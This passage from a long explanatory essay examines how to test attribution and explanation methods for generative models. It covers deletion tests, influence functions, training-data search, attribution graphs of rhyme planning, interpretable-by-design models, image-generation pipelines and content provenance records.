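In every row, the score correctly measures the change from the baseline. But the information the user wants depends on the model's behaviour near the input, which the score doesn't capture. The plain gradient does, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes. The earlier example of a flat function showed the opposite problem, where the gradient missed a large change from the baseline.

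The theorem concerns the worst case, so real models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten neural networks for each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test of whether a feature mattered locally or which way to change it. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

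These experiments did not include generators, and a sentence that is either present or absent doesn't have the range of values the theorem needs. But a similar mistake is still possible with sentences. One prompt stated the museum's opening date in two sentences, and deleting either one had far less effect than its Shapley value suggested.

Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients isn't complete on OLMoE, so the theorem doesn't apply there. That alone doesn't make its scores informative. The deletion results are better evidence, and they support the narrower use of ranking tokens by how much they affect one particular target.

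Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. If each random change to a feature has a 10% chance of revealing that the model depends on it, 22 changes will reveal the dependence about 90% of the time. Prompts can be even simpler to test, since deleting a sentence and rescoring the answer shows whether the answer depends on that sentence.

### Predicting the model's next answer

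A prediction test measures whether an explanation helps a reader predict how a model will respond to a new input. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used it to compare attributions with explanations that models write themselves. They had three language models answer 1,204 pairs of questions, where the two questions in each pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini acted as the reader. It saw the first question and a model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to the second question, once with an explanation of the first answer and once without.

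The attributions came from MExGen. Hong and Roth put them into words with a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the highest-scored sentence. The table gives the percentage-point change in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
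| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's reasons, given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Random sentences raised accuracy by only 4.5 points for Llama, so MExGen's choice of sentence mattered. But the reader may not have learned much about the model. Hong and Roth describe the reader as having the passage, yet the prompts they print contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, a quoted sentence would help by supplying facts from the passage. This could also explain why rewriting removed most of the gain. In one example, the original sentence gave the dates of an invention and its patent, while the rewritten version kept only the patent date.

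Chains of thought also seem to help partly by giving the reader information about the task. When the reader received Llama's reasoning but had to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from this task information and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

The results also depended on the reader. With DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, the gain from Llama's top sentence dropped from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from chain of thought was still 17.9. Human readers might differ from both. In the GPT-2 study by Yin and Neubig, contrastive explanations raised students' accuracy by only about four points.

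A good result shows that an explanation is useful for a certain kind of prediction, but not that it is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's heat map of random punctuation illustrates. A fairer test would give the reader the full passage in both conditions and include random sentences of the same length for comparison.

### A minimum set of tests for one explanation

Suppose an analyst has scored the sentences of a prompt and wants to claim that sentence A led the model to write "In 1931". Five checks would cover the main ways this claim could be wrong:

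1. Write down the target score, the eligible features and the fixed parts, and keep all three the same throughout the tests.
2. Run deletion and insertion tests on the ranking, and compare it with at least five random orders that remove the same amount of text at each step. Include leave-one-out as a second comparison, unless it produced the scores.
3. Replace the top sentence with a fluent alternative, such as one that gives the year as 1950. Rescore both "In 1931" and "In 1950". If the model relies on the sentence, the balance should shift towards 1950.
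4. Randomise the model's weights and recompute the scores. Compare the rankings and the overlap of the top few sentences, since cosine similarity can be misleading.
5. Before changing anything else, predict the effect of two or three new edits from the scores, such as removing sentences B and C together. Then make the edits and compare the results with the predictions.

With an open model and a short prompt, these checks take a few dozen extra runs. The weights need randomising only once for each combination of model and method, but an analyst using a commercial interface has to skip that check. If the interface returns only text, the other checks require generating several answers for each edit and counting how often the date changes. If the ranking does no better than random orders in the deletion test, the analyst shouldn't present it as an explanation, however sensible its top sentence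 looks.

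## What the scores leave out about training and internal computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Attribution scores for the prompt could show that "carrot" and "grab it" made "rabbit" more likely. But the texts from which the model learned its phrasing aren't part of the input, so they can't receive a score. The scores also can't show whether the model had selected "rabbit" before it wrote "His" or only after it wrote "starving".

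### Which training examples changed the model

Influence methods estimate which training examples changed the model in a way that made the output more probable, while similarity searches find training texts that resemble the output. These are separate questions, because how closely a text resembles the couplet is not a reliable guide to how much it affected the model.

The most direct test of an example's influence is to retrain the model without it and measure how the target score changes. Doing this for every document would cost far too much, so influence functions estimate the effect from the finished model. For a training example z, the influence is

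$$I(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\mathsf{T}}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here f is the target score, such as the log-probability of the couplet's second line, $\hat\theta$ is the vector of trained parameters, and L is the training loss on z. The gradient of L shows how z pushed the parameters, and the gradient of f shows how the target score changes when they move. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, and its inverse accounts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the parameters move.

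Suppose a model has one parameter, with a gradient of 2 for f, a Hessian of 4 and a gradient of −6 for L. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−6) = 3, which is positive, so more weight on this example would have made the line more probable. With 1,000 training examples, removing this one would lower the log-probability by about 3 / 1,000 = 0.003.

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it. They also need gradient information for every training example they score. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) call influence functions intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens.

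The estimate can also be wrong because the formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop training large models earlier, so retraining might give a different result. As with repeated facts in a prompt, 500 documents that contain the same phrase may each get a low score, even though the model learned the phrase from them as a group.

Researchers often test training-data attribution methods by fact tracing. In the benchmark described in *TRAK* (2023), they fine-tune a language model on a set of abstracts, select the facts it gets right only afterwards, and check whether a method finds the abstracts that state those facts. The stated aim is to find the examples that caused the model to state a fact, but methods score well by finding examples that express it. A plain word search could therefore do well without measuring influence. Removing the retrieved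 abstracts and fine-tuning again would test whether they caused the model to state the facts.

### Which training texts resemble the output

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's training data for word-for-word matches with its answer. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

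The search is fast because the software has already built a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. For each starting position in the answer, the software needs only one lookup to find the longest match. It finds where the text from that position would fall in the list and checks the entries on either side, since no other entry can match for longer.

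Many of the resulting matches are ordinary phrases. OLMoTrace therefore multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long and contain unusual words. It keeps 23 matches for an answer of 458 tokens. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well their vocabulary fits the prompt and answer. In a test on 98 conversations, everything except the ranking took 4.5 seconds on average.

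When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, the tool matched "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The match shows that the sentence wasn't new, but not that the model learned it from that story, because other documents may contain it too and the model might have produced it without any of them. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for its claims. The documents are also often only loosely related to the answer; GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top-ranked documents at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

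OLMoTrace's search misses sources when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that occur in many programs. OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a 100-point measure of how highly it ranked the true source.

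An exact search is even less useful for images and music, because two recordings of the same melody share almost no identical values. A similarity search must compare numerical representations, and the choice of representation determines whether it finds songs with the same melody, instruments or mood. Influence functions avoid that choice but need a target score, which for a diffusion model might be the network's error when it removes noise added to the finished picture.

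Outsiders can't apply either approach to the couplet, since Anthropic hasn't published Claude's training data.

### Graphs of internal features

To study how Claude 3.5 Haiku composed the line, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that imitates part of the network using 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They used features because many of the network's individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. An attribution graph shows which features raised or lowered the activity of others on one prompt, and how this led to the output. The graphs used to trace influence through a chain of thought connect pieces of text rather than features.

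In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A weaker route led directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Input scores would probably highlight "Dallas" and "capital" whether the model used the Texas features or had memorised the answer.

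### A rhyme chosen before the line

Part of the couplet's graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before "His". There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the graph to show the model finding its rhyme at the end of the line.

These features also affected the words in between. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write a different line that led naturally to "habit". Changing the features affected the final word only when done at the line break.

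They then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. This shows that the features can control the last word, but not that the model wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. For a poem about a bot named Claude, the result was "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing before "green" prepares for it. The effect on "like" is better evidence that the model already represented the ending while composing the line.

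A score over past tokens can't show such a plan. When the model writes "like", an attribution method can divide credit only among the tokens of the request, the first line and "His hunger was", and "rabbit" isn't among them. A map with most of its weight on "grab it" would look the same whether the network had already planned "rabbit" or had only represented the text as verse. The map could still be correct, since the network computed the plan from the prompt, but it would leave out the plan itself.

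Scoring "rabbit" after the model has written it can be more misleading. The graph shows that a representation of "rabbit" had already helped to produce "like". But "like a starving" makes an animal likely, so those words should get much of the credit, and a reader might wrongly conclude that they led the model to "rabbit". Adding up paths through the generated text doesn't fix this, because those paths also run only from earlier words to later ones. Generating the line many times could show that it usually ends in "rabbit", but not when the network settled on that word. Diffusion language models are a partial exception. If one fills in the end of a line before the middle, the ending is part of the input and can receive a score.

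### The limits of the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published cases are successes and cover only a small part of what the model computes. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

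The replacement model also doesn't fully reproduce the original model. The graph represents the difference with error nodes, which nobody can interpret. In an overview with researchers from several organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that groups using smaller open models reproduced many of the original findings. But in many cases, error nodes were so common that they hid the important steps.

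Each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not its general method of addition. As an example of this limit, the overview notes that the graphs show something like a lookup table of number pairs, while other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a form of trigonometry.

The original graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given. They can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to the word it came from. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features.

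Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. Their graph for the couplet passed such tests. An untested graph is weaker evidence, even if its labels are convincing.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Studies of open models in 2026 disagree on how common such planning is. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the average difference in a model's internal state between first lines with one rhyme and first lines with another, then added this difference to the model's state at the end of a new first line. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

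Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of the second line prepared for the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model finish the second line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal and occurs even in models with 1 billion parameters.

However, the last word of the first line was the only position where the intervention worked on all the models. Changing the internal state at "wing" is much like replacing "wing" in the prompt. A model that attended to that word just before producing the rhyme would respond the same way, even if it had no plan at the start of the second line. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly at the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku had its planning features.

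*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested the line break more directly. It trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break, and these worked well on large models from three families. It then replaced that state with one from a prompt that had a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme, although with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could be from 48% to 78%. Almost none switched in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, so these two models had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't rely on it there. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line did change their rhymes.

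Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition, under which a representation counts as a plan only if it causes the later word and also shapes the text before that word to suit it. In their first, simple test, a model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Qwen3 14B, the largest model they studied in detail, usually wrote "an", and suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters always wrote "a".

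Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of this kind when Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters wrote couplets. They could switch the rhyme in the larger models about 40% of the time, but the words the models wrote under this intervention made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. The models seemed to look up the rhyme near the end of the line.

Some of the disagreement may come from how far ahead the studies tested for planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 14B sometimes had features for a specific word a few tokens before producing it, as with "night" in "in the night". Planning a few tokens ahead would also raise the success rate in Maar and colleagues' test, even if the model had no plan for the whole line. A rhyming line is therefore not evidence that a model chose the ending first, and results from Claude or Gemma may not hold for other models.

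Anthropic has since developed natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal state into a written description. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic's NLAs Reveal Claude Planned Rhymes During Couplet Completion* reports that the descriptions for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed it planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". But information can be readable at a given point without the model using it there, as the results from Qwen and Llama show. Regenerating the line after changing the internal state would test whether Opus 4.6 used the plan.

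### A model built to be traced

Guide Labs built interpretability into the training of Steerling-8B, the masked-diffusion model whose Integrated Gradients residuals Nguyen measured, rather than interpreting a finished model. *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts humans can understand and to its training data.

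The input scores measure how much the output changes when a mask replaces a token. Steerling-8B was trained to generate text by filling in masked text, so these scores avoid a common objection to perturbation methods, that the altered inputs are unlike the model's training data.

To trace concepts, the developers labelled the training text with about 33,000 of them, ranging from broad topics to tone. They placed a concept layer between the transformer and the calculation of the logits, and trained its activations to match the labels. The layer also has about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model learned without labels. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report, the logit of an output token y is

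$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept c and $\rho(y)$ is a residual that belongs to no concept. In an invented example, "rabbit" has a logit of 6.0, made up of 3.0 from "animals", 1.5 from "rhyming verse", 0.7 from a discovered concept and 0.8 from the residual. Removing "animals" from the sum lowers the logit by exactly 3.0.

Guide Labs says that more than 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer, and that removing the residual has little effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% includes the discovered concepts, so the share that people can read from the labels is smaller. The company also reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

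The announcement says the training-data tracing shows the data that "drove the output". The technical report says it retrieves the examples whose internal representations are most similar to the output's, and explicitly makes no claim about influence. The feature therefore addresses the same question as OLMoTrace, but compares representations instead of exact words. It might find a poem that expresses the couplet's idea in other words, but it can't show that the poem affected the model.

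A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that training the concepts to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The strongest form of this objection doesn't fit the design described in the technical report, because the concept contributions are terms in the sum that produces the logit. Changing one therefore changes the logit.

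The objection is stronger when applied to what the concepts mean. A unit labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender, a problem known as concept leakage. Guide Labs gives this example and acknowledges that the unit's contribution could then be numerically exact while its label was incomplete. Training the units to match labels is meant to reduce leakage. Guide Labs reports that the model detects its labelled concepts with a score of 96.2%, where 50% is chance. This shows that the units respond to the right texts, but not that they carry no other information. Suppressing "sports" and checking whether gendered words change in texts unrelated to sport would be a direct test.

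The sum also covers only the last step of the calculation. Most of the transformer's computation happens before the concept layer receives its input, and the list of contributions doesn't explain why "animals" was active. If Steerling-8B wrote the couplet, the list could show that "animals" promoted "rabbit". Finding out whether the network had prepared for that ending when it wrote "like" would still require experiments on the layers before the concept layer.

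## What the scores leave out about the system, the people and the reasons

Experiments on a network's layers explain only the model, but a published image usually also depends on other software and on people. Schneider describes some products as essentially one large model with a simple interface. Others combine a language model with separate generators, databases and outside programs, and software called an orchestration application decides what happens next. If a user's prompt includes "search the internet", for example, this software runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and inserts an instruction to answer from them. The model's input then contains text that the user didn't write and may never see.

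### From request to publication

Suppose an art editor at a children's magazine asks an image generator for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", an example request from OpenAI's documentation. The developers of the magazine's software may have put hidden instructions before the request, such as a preferred drawing style. These instructions can change the picture, but a map that scores only the editor's words leaves them out.

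A language model then rewrites the request before passing it to the image model. In OpenAI's example, the new prompt specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf, which the original left unclear. It also describes both animals as cute and friendly and includes the phrase "warm, heartwarming style". An attribution map for the image model could give "heartwarming" a high score even though the editor never used the word. Tracing the word back to the editor's request would take a second attribution, this time to explain the rewritten prompt. OpenAI returns the rewritten prompt to developers, but the editor sees it only if the magazine's software displays it.

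The software may also bring in other pictures. Google's guide to its Gemini image models, *Nano Banana image generation*, includes a sample prompt for finding accurate images of a quetzal, a tropical bird, and then making a wallpaper of one. Schmid's *Developer Guide* (2026) explains that the model can use the photos it finds as visual context. If one of those photos determined the bird's pose, scores for the prompt could link the pose only to the words that triggered the search. The same prompt might also retrieve different photos a month later.

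According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, the company filters all prompts and generated images, and can block a request before generation or the picture afterwards. The developer learns the stage of the block and a broad category, such as violence, but not the filter's internal scores. If the editor rewords a blocked request, the filter has influenced the published image, but the final prompt doesn't show this.

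Developers can also request several images at once, and someone then chooses one. Suppose the scarf has stripes in 10% of the images this prompt produces, and the editor requests eight and picks a striped scarf whenever there is one. The chance that at least one has stripes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Attribution could help explain why the model produces stripes 10% of the time, but the rise to 57% comes from the editor's preference for stripes.

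The editor may then type "Now make it look realistic", the follow-up in OpenAI's example. The new image depends on both the earlier image and the new words. Before publication, the editor might crop the picture and repaint a paw by hand, so a cross-attention map recorded during generation could highlight an area that readers never see.

### The account given with a work

Some researchers in computational creativity, the study of software that makes art, music or stories, want explanations to cover more of this history. Charnley, Pease and Colton argued in *On the Notion of Framing in Computational Creativity* (2012) that the account given with a work is part of its value. They start with Michael Craig-Martin's *An Oak Tree* (1973), a glass of water on a shelf with a text in which the artist claims to have changed it into an oak. They argue that the glass would have no creative value without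 the title and text.

Charnley and colleagues call such accompanying information "framing". For software, they consider three kinds: motivation (why it made the work), intention (what it meant by the work) and process (how it made the work). Computers have an advantage with process because they can store an audit trail of their key decisions. A program that evolves pictures, for example, could show every ancestor of the finished one. But if the program drew on a changing source, such as the web, it may be impossible to recreate that source as it was.

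Charnley and colleagues also argue that framing need not be accurate, since artists sometimes falsify their accounts or keep them vague for effect. They propose that a story generator write the framing while another program makes the work. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, an invented account might be plausible but wouldn't be faithful. Such an account may suit a gallery, but it would mislead an art editor who needed to know whether the otter's pose came from someone else's photograph.

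Llano, d'Inverno and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Computational Creativity*, want systems to explain themselves while the work is in progress. One of their cases is SpeakeSystem, a program that improvised with a saxophonist in a performance commissioned by BBC Radio 3 in 2015. The saxophonist, the designer and an audience member later annotated a recording. The designer could explain that the program occasionally forgets the patterns it has heard, but not what it had been doing at a particular moment.

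Llano and colleagues propose four design principles. A system should have mental models of itself and its collaborators, a long-term memory of past work, the ability to argue for its ideas, and a way to expose its creative process. They illustrate these with an invented conversation between a system and an advertising executive about a toothpaste advert. The system suggests a picture of someone gambling with teeth, because teeth and dice are both white, shiny and cube-shaped. The executive finds the connection to toothpaste too remote. The system recalls that a tagline once rescued an abstract idea, so it proposes one, and it argues that people remember repulsive adverts. It then displays its network of concepts. The executive notices that "dice" and "teeth" aren't directly linked and suggests blending them into one object, which becomes the final advert.

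The explanation in this conversation changes the work, whereas the attribution methods covered so far explain an output that already exists. The conversation illustrates a proposal and doesn't show that such explanations improve real adverts. However, Llano and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI musician continuously displayed its confidence during a performance, and this display improved both the collaboration and the music.

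They also accept that a creative system's explanations may differ from how it really works, though they warn against damaging people's trust. They imagine a reply from SpeakeSystem that shows this danger. When asked about one passage, the program says it was enjoying its partner's playing. SpeakeSystem takes in sound from an instrument and puts out notes for a synthesizer, so the musician would learn more from a log showing whether it had just reset its memory.

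### Explaining the artefact or the algorithm

Das and Varshney (2022), in *Explaining Artificial Intelligence Generation and Creativity*, distinguish explaining how a generative algorithm works from explaining the artefact it produces. Varshney, Rajani and Socher (2020), in *Explaining Creative Artifacts*, do only the latter. Their method links the parts of a work in a chain of associations that a person could follow. It places the parts in a network, where a short distance means a strong association, and looks for the order π with the smallest total distance:

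$$\ell = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} d(\pi_i, \pi_{i+1})$$

Here n is the number of parts and d is the distance between neighbours in the chain. One of their examples is a pastry spice mixture of thyme, clove, tangerine peel oil and two kinds of lavender, among other ingredients. The method can explain clove and lavender flower as a pair because they share several flavour compounds. With invented distances of 1 between clove and lavender, 2 between clove and thyme, and 4 between lavender and thyme, the best chain is lavender, clove, thyme, with a total of 3. Varshney and colleagues suggest using this total to measure novelty, since it is larger for works that connect distant ideas.

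The calculation needs only the finished work and the network. It would give the same chain whether a neural network, a cook or a random draw had picked the spices, so the chain can't be evidence of how they were picked. Varshney and colleagues accept this and call the system's inner workings irrelevant to their purpose. They hadn't yet tested the chains on people. For the magazine's illustration, a chain might connect the hug to the scarf through warmth, even though the picture's warm style came from the automatic rewriting.

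### Generators that people can explore

*Exploring XAI for the Arts* (Bryan-Kinns, Banar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 87 papers on AI music systems and found that the systems offered little explanation. In 73 papers, the system generated music without human collaboration, and in 41 it offered no real-time interaction. In 76, users could tell that the system had produced some music but could not reliably tell what it had done with their input. The review covered research papers, so commercial products may differ.

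Bryan-Kinns and colleagues built an alternative from MeasureVAE, a model that encodes one bar of melody as 256 numbers and decodes them into a new bar. They trained it on 20,000 Irish folk tunes. Ordinarily, nobody can tell what changing one of the numbers will do. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues tied the first four to rhythmic complexity, range of pitch, number of notes and average jump between notes. For each of these properties, training compares pairs of melodies and adds a penalty:

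$$\left[\tanh(\Delta z) - \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta a)\right]^2$$

Δz is the difference between the two melodies in the chosen number, and Δa is their difference in the musical property. The function sgn keeps only the sign of Δa, and tanh squeezes Δz into the range from −1 to 1. If one melody has more notes than the other, the penalty is about 0.001 when its number is higher by 2 and about 3.9 when its number is lower by 2. The model therefore learns to put melodies in the same order by number as by property.

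After training, each of the four numbers predicted its property with a score of 0.80 to 0.99, compared with almost zero in a model trained without the penalty. The model reproduced unseen melodies nearly as accurately as before (99.68% against 99.77%). In the interface, the user drags a point across two pads and immediately sees and hears the resulting melody.

This lets users run the experiment themselves instead of reading an attribution score. They can see how the melody changes when they ask for more notes, but not why the model wrote a particular note. The other 252 numbers remain unexplained, and the approach requires training the model for this purpose.

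Artists may also want different things from an explanation. Bryan-Kinns (2024), in *Reflections on Explainable AI for the Arts (XAIxArts)*, points out that art has no correct output, so an artist may want to know how to reproduce an error rather than remove it. A live performer needs an explanation immediately, while other artists may work with a model for years. Some participants in the workshop Bryan-Kinns describes worried that explaining a work thoroughly could reduce its meaning, because interpretation is part of the audience's experience.

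In *XAIxArts Manifesto*, Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues (2025) turned ideas from a later workshop with 39 participants into a call to action. They object that most explanations of AI are technical or aimed at productivity. The manifesto has four themes: fairness and inclusion, artistic practice as a source of explanation, hacking and glitches, and openness. They also want explanations to cover training data and energy use, which scores for a prompt can't do. They encourage artists to use glitches to reveal a model's inner workings and limits. A glitch can show that a model fails on a certain input, but finding out why still requires changing that input and comparing the results.

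### The model's own reasons

If the art editor asked the language model why it put the scarf on the otter, the reply would be another generated text and might not match what led to the choice. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answers and its explanations depend on the same words in the question.

Admoni and colleagues used two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and four sets of multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the model wrote five explanations of it. The researchers scored the words of the question twice, once with the answer's log-probability as the target and once with the explanation's, and compared the two rankings by Spearman correlation. The full collection contains more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations.

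The average correlation was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients, depending on the model and questions. Correlations also varied between explanations of the same answer. For the larger model on commonsense questions, the lowest of the five LIME correlations averaged 0.05 and the highest 0.32. In one example, the smaller model chose the answer "windy", mainly because of that word and "sails". Its best explanation described wind filling the sails, while its worst emphasised calm seas. Correct answers did not have consistently higher correlations than wrong ones.

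Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer explanations with high correlations. This raised the larger model's average LIME correlation on commonsense questions from 0.18 to 0.21, with little change in accuracy. But training on LIME scores mostly failed to improve the Integrated Gradients correlations, and vice versa.

The two methods also ranked the explanations differently. The same explanation out of five came first under both methods about 20% of the time, and the top three overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures. An explanation that looks consistent under one method may therefore look no better than average under another.

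The correlation doesn't prove whether an explanation is true or false. It could be low for a true explanation because an explanation is much longer than a multiple-choice answer and may depend on more of the question. The model also writes the explanation after the answer, so some of the question's influence on it may be indirect. The correlation could be high for a false explanation because the answer and the explanation may both depend on "sails" even if the explanation misstates why the word mattered. The study covers only fairly small models and multiple-choice questions.

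A more direct test is to change whatever the stated reason mentions. If the model replies that it gave the scarf to the otter because "otter" came just before "with an orange scarf", the editor can swap the animals and have the model rewrite the request many times. If the reason is correct, the scarf should then usually go to the cat. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer needs the same kind of check, because resampling has shown that some sentences in such reasoning have little effect on the outcome.

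### Production records

Software can also record how a file is produced. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for such records, called Content Credentials. The software that makes or edits a file writes statements about it and signs them with a cryptographic key. The record also includes a code computed from the file's contents, so later changes to the file or the record can be detected.

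C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) requires the record for a newly generated image to include the time, the tool and a label for AI-generated content. The model's name, the prompt, any reference images and settings such as the random seed are optional. Later entries can list edits, label them as human or AI, and mark the affected region, such as a face replaced between 32.5 and 47 seconds into a video. In another example from C2PA, a newspaper's credential records that an editor opened a photojournalist's picture and cropped it. A separate specification, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation document their relationship to a file.

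A detailed credential for the cat and otter could therefore include the retrieved photos, the seed and the repainted paw, but it might still leave out the editor's request. C2PA's example records the prompt that the image model received, which here would be the rewritten version. Recording both would take two entries. Some developers may prefer to leave prompts out, because they can contain personal information and C2PA advises developers to get the author's consent before including them.

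A valid signature confirms who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its statements are true. The white paper describes no standard entry for rejected candidates or for requests that a filter blocked. It also allows software to shorten a file's history by summarising part of it. Even a complete list of edits wouldn't show why the editor made them.

C2PA designed its standard to be opt-in. The 2026 white paper gives no adoption figures, but it includes instructions for handling images that an AI tool returns without a credential. A missing credential is therefore not evidence that an image is a photograph. Google adds a watermark called SynthID to every image from its Nano Banana models. The watermark can help identify an image as generated, but it doesn't provide a history of prompts and edits.

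### What a record can't replace

Attribution methods were designed to relate an output to its input, not to supply such a history. A map can do this well even if it omits the filter and the editor. A production record lists events but doesn't show which of them affected the output. For example, a credential might list a watercolour painting as a reference image and a prompt containing the word "watercolour". As with a fact stated twice in a prompt, finding out which one mattered requires generating new images without the painting, without the word, and without both.

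A record makes this test easier because it can supply the prompt, seed and settings. The analyst also needs the same model, and access to it may not last. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 on October 23, 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat old requests to it.

Attribution can cover more of the production process if the analyst treats the steps of that process as eligible features. To measure the effect of the automatic rewriting, for example, the analyst could run the image model 20 times on the original request and 20 times on the rewritten one. If the otter wears the scarf in 11 images from the original and 18 from the rewritten version, the estimated effect is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, with a standard error of about 0.13, so the rewriting probably made the scarf more likely to appear. The editor's choice among candidates is harder to test this way, because the editor will remember the first choice.

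### Matching the evidence to the question

| Question about the artefact | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Which words made this detail more likely? | Attribution scores that pass a deletion test, or new images made without those words |
| What prompt did the image model receive? | The rewritten prompt and any hidden instructions, saved by the software |
| Did a retrieved photo affect the result? | A record of the photo, then new images made with and without it |
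| Did a filter change the request? | The developer's log of blocked requests, with the wording before and after |
| Why did this candidate reach publication? | The rejected candidates, and an account from the person who chose |
| Which parts did a person alter? | Saved versions, or a credential that marks edited regions |
| Who made the file, when and with which tool? | A signed credential with an identity statement, if its signer is trustworthy |
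| Is the model's stated reason correct? | New outputs after changing what the reason mentions |
| What did the artist want to express? | The artist's own account, including notes made at the time |
| Which training examples contributed? | Influence estimates, checked by retraining where possible |
| Did the model plan this ending in advance? | Experiments that change its internal state before it writes the ending |
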